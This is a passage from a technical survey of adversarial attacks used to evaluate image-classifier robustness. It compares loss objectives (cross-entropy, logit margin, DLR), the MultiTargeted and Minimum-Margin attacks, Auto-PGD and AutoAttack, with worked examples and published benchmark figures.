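| f_2: (max_{k≠t} p_k − p_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f_3: smooth version of f_2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f_4: (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f_5: a logarithm of p_t | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| f_6: (max_{k≠t} h_k − h_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
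| f_7: smooth version of f_6 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The sizes are averages over successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for f_2 comes from the easier 44% of cases. The most informative comparison is between f_2 and f_6, which differ only in that f_2 compares probabilities and f_6 compares logits. They reach zero on exactly the same images, because softmax keeps the classes in order, but f_2 failed on more than half of the random targets and f_6 never failed.

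In Carlini and Wagner's results, cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% larger than those of f_6, although they call it the worst performer. The formula they print for f_5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If they meant −log(2p_t), then f_5 is cross-entropy plus a constant, and a better gradient can't explain why it scored better than cross-entropy.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to whether a single c can work throughout the attack. Near the clean image the gradient of p_t is tiny, so c has to be huge for the attack to move at all. Near the decision boundary the gradient is about half a million times larger, and with the same c the size of the perturbation no longer affects the attack. This explains the poor results of f_4, for which the average c was a million. The explanation doesn't fit targeted cross-entropy, whose exact gradient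 is already large at the clean image. It also has little bearing on PGD, which has no c and takes steps of a fixed size.

Using logits is not enough. One version of Papernot and colleagues' attack also used logits, but it compared the target's logit with the sum of all the others. It would reject a pixel change that raised the target's logit by 10 if the change also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the model had no chance of predicting that class. The maximum in f_6 avoids this by comparing the target's logit only with the largest of the others.

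### The margin in both forms

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on f_6, with one added setting, κ:

f(x') = max( max_{k≠t} h_k(x') − h_t(x'), −κ )

With the sign reversed, so that PGD can climb it, the targeted objective is

h_t(x') − max_{k≠t} h_k(x')

and the untargeted one is the best wrong logit minus the true logit:

max_{k≠y} h_k(x') − h_y(x')

Including κ caps both objectives at κ. Carlini and Wagner presented only the targeted form. They regarded an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

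If j is the strongest wrong class, the gradient of the untargeted margin is ∇h_j − ∇h_y. For the targeted margin it is ∇h_t − ∇h_j, where j is now the strongest class other than t. In both cases, the two logit gradients have weights of 1 and −1, however confident the network is.

The untargeted margin is closely related to cross-entropy. Subtracting the loss for class j from the loss for class y cancels the logarithm that both contain:

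L(x', y) − L(x', j) = h_j(x') − h_y(x')

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that the margin is the sum of two cross-entropy objectives, an untargeted one and a targeted one aimed at the strongest wrong class. When the network is confident, the untargeted part has almost no gradient, so nearly all of the margin's gradient comes from the targeted part.

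### Asking for a margin of κ

With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the target's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. With a higher κ, it continues until the target's logit exceeds every other by at least κ. At κ = 20, the network assigns the target about 485 million times the probability of the next most likely class.

Carlini and Wagner varied κ to test transfer, meaning whether an adversarial example made on one network also fools another. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked the first with κ between 0 and 40, and tested the resulting examples on the second. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%. With a defensively distilled second network, it reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it, and the attacker did not need the distilled network's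 gradients.

This was an early way to seek equally strong adversarial examples, since every successful image has a final margin of at least κ on the first network. However, the attacks can still change the logits by different amounts. With κ = 20, the margin has to rise by at least 25 if the target logit starts 5 below the highest other logit, and by at least 35 if it starts 15 below. Carlini and Wagner also did not hold the perturbation size fixed. A higher κ generally requires a larger perturbation, which may account for part of the increase in transfer.

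### From the smallest perturbation to a fixed ball

The original attack has no fixed budget, and even its l-infinity version searches for the smallest ε that works. Penalising only the largest pixel change would give a gradient for that one pixel alone, so Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks under each of three distance measures. For random targets, the average l2 size of the perturbation rose with distillation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value, though the CIFAR-10 perturbations nearly doubled in size. On MNIST they also varied the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation with perturbation size (−0.05). In Papernot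 and colleagues' original tests, attack success had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100.

Later researchers used this attack's objective in PGD, where ε is fixed and the attack tries to maximise the margin. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, classify PGD as an attack that uses its whole budget to lower the network's confidence, and Carlini and Wagner's attack as one that minimises perturbation size. "CW" refers to both the original attack and the margin objective, so a result with that label may come from either kind of attack.

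SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* runs untargeted PGD twice on a distilled MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 and 200 steps, changing only the objective. Accuracy stays at 100% with cross-entropy but falls to 0% with the logit difference. The test uses only three images.

### Which objective works better

Adversarially trained networks are a less extreme test than distilled ones, and the margin usually does better on them too. Antoniou and colleagues ran 100-step PGD with each objective on 25 such networks. The margin gave the lower robust accuracy on 22, cross-entropy did on two, and the two objectives tied on one. The largest gap was 6.3 points, in the margin's favour. Xie, Zheng and colleagues compared the objectives on 29 networks. The margin did better on all 18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and on eight of the 11 trained on ImageNet. Both groups took their networks from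 the same public collection, RobustBench, so the two results are not fully independent.

Yu and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. On each of five MNIST networks, cross-entropy was better by at most 0.24 points. On CIFAR-10, one defence kept 79.12% accuracy under cross-entropy but only 40.07% under the margin. Rescaling the logits before applying cross-entropy lowered the accuracy to 40.15%, so the apparent robustness came from the scale of the logits.

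Cross-entropy and the logit margin differ in scale, and they can also be maximised at different points in the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, three classes and an l2 budget of 0.8, starting from the point (0, −1). The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, (0, 0.8), fails, while the one that maximises the margin, (0.57, 0.57), succeeds. A classifier with logits 0, x_1 + x_2 and x_2 − x_1, where the first class is the true one, behaves this way. Maximising cross-entropy raises both wrong logits to −0.2, which is still below the true logit of 0. Maximising the margin raises one to 0.13 and leaves the other at −1.00, which is enough because an attack needs only one wrong logit to exceed the true one.

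The margin's focus on one class can also be a weakness. Xie, Zheng and colleagues argue that maximising cross-entropy explores several wrong classes at once but may fail to concentrate on the best one, whereas maximising the margin leaves out the alternatives. The attack cannot always push the wrong class that starts out strongest past the true class within the budget. As a compromise, they propose maximising the difference in probabilities, p_j − p_y, which gave lower robust accuracy than either objective on all 29 networks. But its gradient also vanishes when the network is very confident, so it would be a poor choice against defensive distillation.

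In image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the size of the gradient matters even with sign steps. The attack sums the loss over all pixels before taking the sign of the gradient, so pixels with large gradients outweigh the rest. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports that PGD with cross-entropy therefore focuses too much on pixels where the network already gives the true class a low probability, and has difficulty changing those the network classifies confidently.

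Using the objectives in sequence often works better than using either alone. Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 steps with cross-entropy and 50 with the margin, and lowered robust accuracy on all 25 networks by 0.4 to 2.6 points more than the better single objective did. The order seems to matter. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tested an adaptive version of PGD with cross-entropy and a rescaled margin. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 70.28% under cross-entropy alone and 68.23% under the rescaled margin alone. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the rescaled margin gave 67.67% with about the same amount of computation, while the reverse order gave 69.55%.

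## The MultiTargeted attack: untargeted evaluation by a series of targeted runs

An untargeted attack on the logit margin moves the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if that class can't overtake the true one within the budget. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack replaces this single objective with a separate targeted run for each wrong class. It is still an untargeted attack overall, because any wrong answer counts as a success.

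### Exchanging the maxima

Let B be the box of allowed images around x. An ideal untargeted attack would find the largest margin that any wrong class has anywhere in B. If this value is positive, the box contains an adversarial example, and if it is negative, the box contains none. The value stays the same when the two maxima trade places:

max_{x'∈B} max_{k≠y} [h_k(x') − h_y(x')] = max_{k≠y} max_{x'∈B} [h_k(x') − h_y(x')]

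For any network, both sides equal the largest entry in a table with a row for each wrong class and a column for each image in the box, where each entry is that class's margin on that image. The left side takes the largest entry in each column and then the largest of those, while the right side does the same with rows.

The right side has a separate problem for each wrong class t, and each problem is a targeted run with the objective h_t(x') − h_y(x'). This objective is less demanding than Carlini and Wagner's targeted margin because t has to beat only y, not every other class.

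The equality holds for exact maxima. PGD only approximates them, and it can do much better on one side than on the other.

### When the nearest class is out of reach

Take a linear classifier with two pixels and three classes, where class 1 is the true one:

h_1 = 8

h_2 = 10x_1 + 10x_2 − 5

h_3 = 45 − 40x_1 − 50x_2

The clean image is (0.50, 0.50), ε is 0.10, and the step size is 0.05. Both attacks below start from the clean image and maximise a margin.

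| | Pixels | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.50, 0.50) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Untargeted, step 1 | (0.55, 0.55) | 8 | 6 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Untargeted, step 2 | (0.60, 0.60) | 8 | 7 | −9 | 1 |
| Targeted at class 3, step 1 | (0.45, 0.45) | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Targeted at class 3, step 2 | (0.40, 0.40) | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Class 2 is the strongest wrong class at the start, so the untargeted attack raises both pixels. After two steps it reaches the corner where h_2 is highest, but h_2 is still 1 below the true class's logit, and more steps would change nothing. Class 3 starts further behind, but its logit responds much more strongly to the pixels, so the run that targets it succeeds. An untargeted attack using cross-entropy would fail in the same way as the one using the margin, because class 2 starts with about 148 times the probability of class 3.

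Random restarts help only if one of them starts where class 3 already scores higher than class 2, which is true in 15% of this box. Two random starts would succeed 28% of the time, and it would take 19 to reach 95%. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed.

An untargeted attack can also lose time by switching between classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* calls this class drift and tests a remedy for attacks that use no gradients. After a few iterations, the attack picks the most probable wrong class and targets it from then on. On a standard ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of the SimBA attack from 43% to 70%, while targeting a random class lowered it to 14%. With the fixed target, Square Attack improved from 85.0% to 98.0% when it used cross-entropy, but stayed at 98.7% when it used the margin, which already tracks the strongest wrong class. Attacks on the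 margin are therefore probably hurt more by settling on a poor class, as in the two-pixel example, than by class drift.

Real robust networks show signs of this. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks and found that untargeted attacks mostly produced a few kinds of error, such as confusing cats with dogs or cars with trucks. This could mean that the other classes were out of reach, but on one of the networks, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, measured 50.26% accuracy after five untargeted runs of an adaptive PGD and 41.74% after nine targeted ones. The four extra runs probably don't explain the gap, because when Schwinn and colleagues gave an untargeted attack on this network ten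 times as many steps, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

MultiTargeted changes only the objective of each restart:

1. Take the next wrong class t from the list.
2. Start from a random point in the box.
3. Run PGD on h_t(x') − h_y(x') for a fixed number of steps, clipping after each one.
4. If the network misclassifies any image along the way, keep that image and stop.
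5. Otherwise return to 1, going through the list as many times as the computing budget allows.

Gowal and colleagues used Adam instead of plain sign steps. Adam is an update rule that averages recent gradients and adapts the step for each pixel. They set the step size to 0.1 for the first half of each run, 0.01 for the next quarter, and 0.001 for the last quarter.

MultiTargeted provably finds the largest possible margin under three assumptions: the set of allowed images is convex, as the l-infinity box is; the logits are linear functions of the pixels throughout that set; and every wrong class gets at least one run. Because the logits are linear, h_t − h_y is linear too, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower peak. With enough steps, it reaches the maximum for its target class from any starting point. Since every wrong class gets a run, one run targets the class with the largest attainable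 margin. The order of the maxima over classes and images can be exchanged, so that run's result is the overall maximum.

Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee even on a linear classifier. The largest of several linear functions is convex, and a convex function on a box can have local maxima at different corners. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the wrong classes was within reach, the rate was 92.39%. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach, and on a robust network usually only a few are.

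Deep networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them exactly. But Gowal and colleagues expected it to hold approximately for adversarially trained networks, which tend to be close to linear around each image. They also constructed a non-convex search region in which ordinary PGD succeeds from more starting points than MultiTargeted does.

### Results with equal numbers of steps

In the main comparison, each attack used the same total number of gradient steps per image. These are the results for three public networks, two trained by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training.

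| Network | ε | Steps per image | Accuracy, ordinary PGD | Accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point more than ordinary PGD with 180 random starts. The gain is small, but in a separate test on four CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's results had stopped improving with more restarts. On the Mądry network, MultiTargeted with one run per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

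If anything, the comparison favoured PGD. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's optimiser, step size and loss for each network and reported the best version, but they used the same settings for MultiTargeted throughout.

MNIST is the exception, which they attribute to a lack of linearity. They measured linearity by collecting the gradients of the logits at 100 random points in the box and checking how far these pointed in the same few directions. The Mądry MNIST network was less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks, so restarts mattered more than the choice of objective. They also trained two MNIST networks of their own. On the larger one, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 91.98%, compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. On the smaller and more linear one, MultiTargeted was stronger, reducing accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for PGD. These results fit the explanation,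 though three networks are a small sample.

The ImageNet tests covered three networks trained against random targets at ε = 16/255, including Xie and colleagues' network with smoothing blocks and its counterpart without them. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all three when it tried two or more targets per image. Xie and colleagues had found that the smoothing blocks helped under random-target attacks, and the network that had them also did better under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two networks were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The blocks' apparent benefit against an attacker who accepts any error arose because the weaker attack missed errors that MultiTargeted found, though the blocks may still help against an attacker who needs a particular wrong class.

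### Why computation has to be equal

Both attacks here have the same goal and the same ε, and what the researcher wants to know is which one searches better. Success can't be held equal, because it is the result. Computation has to be, because almost any search finds more adversarial examples if it runs for longer. Gowal and colleagues therefore set

steps × restarts (ordinary PGD) = steps × restarts per target × targets (MultiTargeted)

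Without this rule, MultiTargeted would get nine times as many attempts when it has nine targets. This can reverse the ranking of the attacks, as it did on the Mądry MNIST network. With 180,000 steps each, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.49% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.89%. With nine times as many steps, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.45% and looked like the better attack.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger gap. Its strongest CIFAR-10 network kept 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. PGD took 4,000 steps per image and MultiTargeted up to 36,000, so these figures alone don't show that the targets caused the whole 4.8-point gap. But the researchers also tried untargeted PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, 100,000 steps in all, and it was a slightly weaker attack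 than their 4,000-step version. More untargeted restarts would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts every forward and backward pass instead of iterations, because some attacks run the network several times per iteration, for example to tune their own settings. An ordinary PGD step and a MultiTargeted step each take one forward and one backward pass, so it is fair to compare these two attacks by number of steps.

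### The cost of many classes

The number of runs grows with the number of classes. The table assumes 200 steps per run.

| Classes | Targets | Steps per image, one run per target | Steps per image, 20 runs per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 19,800 | 396,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 199,800 | 3,996,000 |

These are upper limits, since an attack can stop at its first success, but many of the runs fail against a robust network. If the total is fixed instead, each target gets fewer steps. For example, 36,000 steps divided among 999 targets leaves only 36 for each. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem when looking for the easiest target on ImageNet, and they tried 100 random classes instead of all 999.

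Gowal and colleagues instead targeted only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. This also ranks the classes by margin, since the true logit is the same for every candidate. On three of their four CIFAR-10 networks, targeting the top two classes was enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD. The theorem no longer applies because it requires a run for every class. In the two-pixel example, targeting only the top class would fail.

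### Trying the most promising targets first

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) develops this shortcut. Its attack ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the clean image, keeps the top three or five, and targets them in that order until one run succeeds. This limits the number of runs to three or five, however many classes the dataset has. Each run maximises h_t − h_y with an adaptive step size.

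The three-target version took 76.36% less time than attacking every wrong class on CIFAR-10, and 98.51% less on CIFAR-100. Most of the saving comes from attacking fewer targets, which on CIFAR-100 means three of the 99 wrong classes, or about 3%. Stopping early accounts for the rest. With 20 steps per run, reducing the targets from nine to three raised measured accuracy by only about 0.4 points on both datasets.

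They also compared the attack with others, including two versions of AutoAttack, on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255. One of the AutoAttack versions adds targeted runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 26.45% | 60 s |
| PGD on the margin, 20 steps | 49.95% | 62 s | 25.60% | 64 s |
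| Minimum-Margin, 3 targets, 20 steps each | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s |
| Minimum-Margin, 5 targets, 20 steps each | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s |
| Minimum-Margin, 9 targets, 100 steps each | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted version | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 23.07% | 2,187 s |
| AutoAttack with targeted runs | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s |

Gao and colleagues say that their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack with 3% of the computation. On CIFAR-10, that figure comes from comparing the three-target version with the untargeted AutoAttack, which still reduced accuracy slightly more. The nine-target version saved less time but gives a cleaner comparison, because it matched the stronger AutoAttack in about a quarter of the time.

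The targeted runs can use more computation than 20-step PGD, because three targets allow up to 60 steps. In another of their CIFAR-10 tests, with steps of 1/255, 40 steps of PGD on the margin reduced accuracy to 48.45%, while three targeted runs of 20 steps each reduced it to 47.50%. The extra steps therefore seem to explain only part of the advantage.

Ranking by margin can still miss the right class. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed, although attacks succeeded on the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Their method, MALT, also considers how quickly each gap can close. It ranks a target by

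(h_y − h_t) / ‖∇h_t − ∇h_y‖

and tries the smallest values first. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the l2 distance to the point where the two classes tie. Under an l-infinity budget, the matching denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient values, which makes the ratio the ε that each target needs. In the two-pixel example, class 2 needs 3/20 = 0.15 and class 3 needs 8/90 = 0.089. Only class 3 is within reach at ε = 0.10, even though its margin is much worse.

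MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the best nine. It takes at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. On five robust ImageNet networks, it left accuracy 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, or one to three images out of 5,000. The better ranking therefore mainly saves time. Ranking by logit misses few images on these networks, at least when the attack tries nine classes and AutoAttack's other components also run.

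More targets aren't always the best use of a limited budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to divide 12,000 passes per image among several attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Under the l-infinity distance, it allocated 8,700 passes to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs, whereas under l2 it allocated 4,700 to targeted runs. The algorithm minimised perturbation size across many networks, so these allocations don't contradict the results at a fixed ε. They suggest that the value of an extra target depends on the attack and the distance measure, and that an evaluator should compare it with the value of another restart.

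## AutoAttack: a logit objective that ignores shift and scale

With MultiTargeted, the researcher must choose a step size, a schedule for reducing it and a number of restarts. Croce and Hein wanted an attack that needs no such choices. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they argue that poor testing had made it hard to tell good defences from bad ones, even when researchers tried to follow the published guidelines.

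They blamed ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy objective. The best step size differs from network to network, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the cross-entropy but none of the decisions. To fix these problems, they introduced Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and a new objective, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). AutoAttack combines these with two older attacks.

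### Shift and scale

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 6, 4, 2 and 0, and class 1 is the true class. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to every logit, or of doubling every logit.

| | Original | All logits + 10 | All logits × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 16, 14, 12, 10 | 12, 8, 4, 0 |
| Network's answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.982 |
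| Cross-entropy | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.018 |
| Margin of class 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. The constant also cancels in any difference of logits, so the shift changes neither the cross-entropy nor the margin.

Both change when the logits are rescaled. Doubling the logits keeps their order on every image, so the doubled network makes the same predictions as the original and is equally robust. But it also doubles the margin and any attack utility measured in logits, so a utility of 8 would become 16.

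Changing the scale also alters the cross-entropy attack. Doubling the logits raises class 2's share of the weight on the wrong classes in the untargeted gradient from 87% to 98%, so the attack concentrates more on the leading wrong class. With a large enough factor, the wrong-class probabilities round to zero and the gradient disappears, as on defensively distilled networks. Croce and Hein found this on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% under the targeted form of DLR.

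The margin is much less sensitive to rescaling, which leaves the signs of its gradient unchanged, as it did with the four-pixel classifier. Croce and Hein object that an extreme rescaling could in principle still hide the gradient.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

To remove the scale, DLR divides the margin by another difference of logits. Let s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ s_3 ≥ s_4 be the four highest logits at x', in order. The untargeted objective is

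DLR(x', y) = (max_{k≠y} h_k(x') − h_y(x')) / (s_1 − s_3)

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The denominator has to be a difference between logits because dividing by a single logit would make the ratio depend on shift again. In the example, dividing the margin by the largest logit gives −2/6 = −0.33, but after adding 10 to every logit it gives −2/16 = −0.125.

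The denominator uses s_3 instead of s_2 so that PGD has a gradient to follow. While the network still classifies the image correctly, the true logit is s_1 and the best wrong logit is s_2, so dividing by s_1 − s_2 would always give −1. With s_3, the value lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

The targeted objective has a different denominator:

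DLR(x', y, t) = (h_t(x') − h_y(x')) / (s_1 − (s_3 + s_4)/2)

If the targeted loss kept s_1 − s_3 as its denominator, it would equal −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this. In the example, the untargeted denominator is 6 − 2 = 4 and the targeted one is 6 − (2 + 0)/2 = 5.

| Objective | Original logits | All logits × 2 |
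|---|---|---|
| Untargeted DLR | −2/4 = −0.5 | −4/8 = −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, class 2 | −2/5 = −0.4 | −4/10 = −0.4 |
| Targeted DLR, class 3 | −4/5 = −0.8 | −8/10 = −0.8 |
| Targeted DLR, class 4 | −6/5 = −1.2 | −12/10 = −1.2 |

The denominator changes during the attack, so it does more than set the scale. At the original logits, the untargeted DLR gradient has weights of −0.125 on class 1, +0.25 on class 2 and −0.125 on class 3. A small decrease in the third logit therefore raises DLR as much as the same decrease in the true one. If class 3 falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.4, although the image is no closer to being misclassified. Croce and Hein intended DLR to favor points where the top two logits are close and the third is well below them, but the attack can partly optimize a logit that doesn't affect the outcome.

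### A step size that follows progress

Auto-PGD asks the researcher only for the number of steps, N. It then works as follows.

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole box.
2. Take a sign step and clip. Move three quarters of the way to the resulting point, add a quarter of the previous move, and clip again.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Halve it too if the best value found so far has not improved since then and the last checkpoint left the step size alone.
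4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far.

For N = 100, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early, large steps explore the box, and the later ones refine the best point. If every checkpoint leads to a halving, the step size is ε/64 after step 93. With N = 1,000, the first checkpoint comes after step 220, so a larger iteration budget allows longer exploration. Ordinary PGD takes the same first 100 steps regardless of its iteration budget, and in Croce and Hein's tests its loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small.

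They compared Auto-PGD with six fixed versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to the new one. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Of the six, the version in the table, with momentum and steps of ε/4, most often did best.

| Objective | Average robust accuracy, fixed steps of ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
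|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The objective mattered more than the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered the average by four to five points, while replacing fixed steps with Auto-PGD lowered it by one to two. Auto-PGD also beat the best of the six fixed versions on 32 to 37 of the 43 networks, depending on the objective. Most of the exceptions were networks on which a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that those defences distorted the gradients, so PGD with huge steps did well by acting as a kind of random search.

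DLR's advantage over the margin comes mainly from a few networks. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Xie, Zheng and colleagues attacked 29 highly ranked networks, none of which made the margin fail this badly, and PGD with the margin gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD with DLR on 28 of them. Ignoring the scale of the logits therefore makes an evaluation more reliable on networks with unusual logits, but makes the attack slightly weaker on the others.

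### When fixed steps go in circles

A fixed step size can also trap PGD in a loop. Suppose ε is 8 levels, the step is 2 levels, and the loss is highest when one pixel has moved up by 3. Its offset moves from 0 to 2 to 4, then alternates between 2 and 4. Pixels that the gradient keeps pushing outwards stay at the limit. Once every pixel either stays fixed or alternates, PGD keeps revisiting the same images.

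Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) turn this into a stopping rule in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each step of ordinary PGD depends only on the current image, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will cycle through the same images forever, and continuing is useless if none of them fooled the network. Their version stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs.

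They ran untargeted PGD with up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on 12 robust networks, with and without the rule. Robust accuracy was identical in all 12 cases. On the five ImageNet networks, the rule saved between 42% and 92% of the steps. On four of the seven CIFAR networks it saved more than 95%, but on two it saved less than 2%, because the attack rarely repeated an image within 1,000 steps. Nearly all the savings came from images on which PGD failed. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps.

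The rule doesn't carry over directly to Auto-PGD, because its next step also depends on the previous move and on a changing step size. Doldo and colleagues argue that Auto-PGD is often the weaker attack anyway. With cross-entropy loss and 500 steps per image, it left robust accuracy higher than their plain PGD did on five of seven CIFAR networks, by as much as 11 points.

That result is hard to accept. One of the five networks is a CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein had also tested. They measured 61.74% robust accuracy under a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, whereas Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% after five such runs. More runs can't make an attack this much weaker, so something in the later set-up probably went wrong. In Xie, Zheng and colleagues' tests with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat ordinary PGD on 26 of 29 networks, but by at most 0.41 points. Ordinary PGD is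 therefore nearly as strong on these networks, and cycle detection can greatly reduce the computation it needs.

### Four attacks, two of them targeted

AutoAttack runs the following attacks on each image.

| Attack | Goal of each run | Length | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class | 1 run of 100 steps | the highest loss in the box |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | one chosen class | 9 runs of 100 steps | the highest targeted DLR in the box |
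| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | one chosen class | 9 runs of 100 steps | the smallest change that succeeds |
| Square Attack | any wrong class | 5,000 queries | a successful change, by random search without gradients |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version compares only the target class with the true class. AutoAttack keeps cross-entropy untargeted partly because it did best against randomised defences, whose output for the same image can vary. An image just across the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run, so it helps that cross-entropy keeps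 lowering the true class's probability after the first error.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of DLR because it found more adversarial examples. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs. The difference was usually between one and four percentage points, but on one CIFAR-10 network robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the targeted version was worse on six of nine networks.

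The targeted version had 1.8 times as many steps, but Schwinn and colleagues' longer untargeted runs suggest that this doesn't explain the largest gaps.

### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, with the same settings throughout. Robust accuracy was below the published figure on 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points on 13 networks and 30 points on eight. On the remaining network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points above the published figure, which the defence's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

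These are five of the networks, with robust accuracy under each attack alone and under all four together. The first four are CIFAR-10 networks.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
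| A replacement for softmax cross-entropy in training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all activations | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
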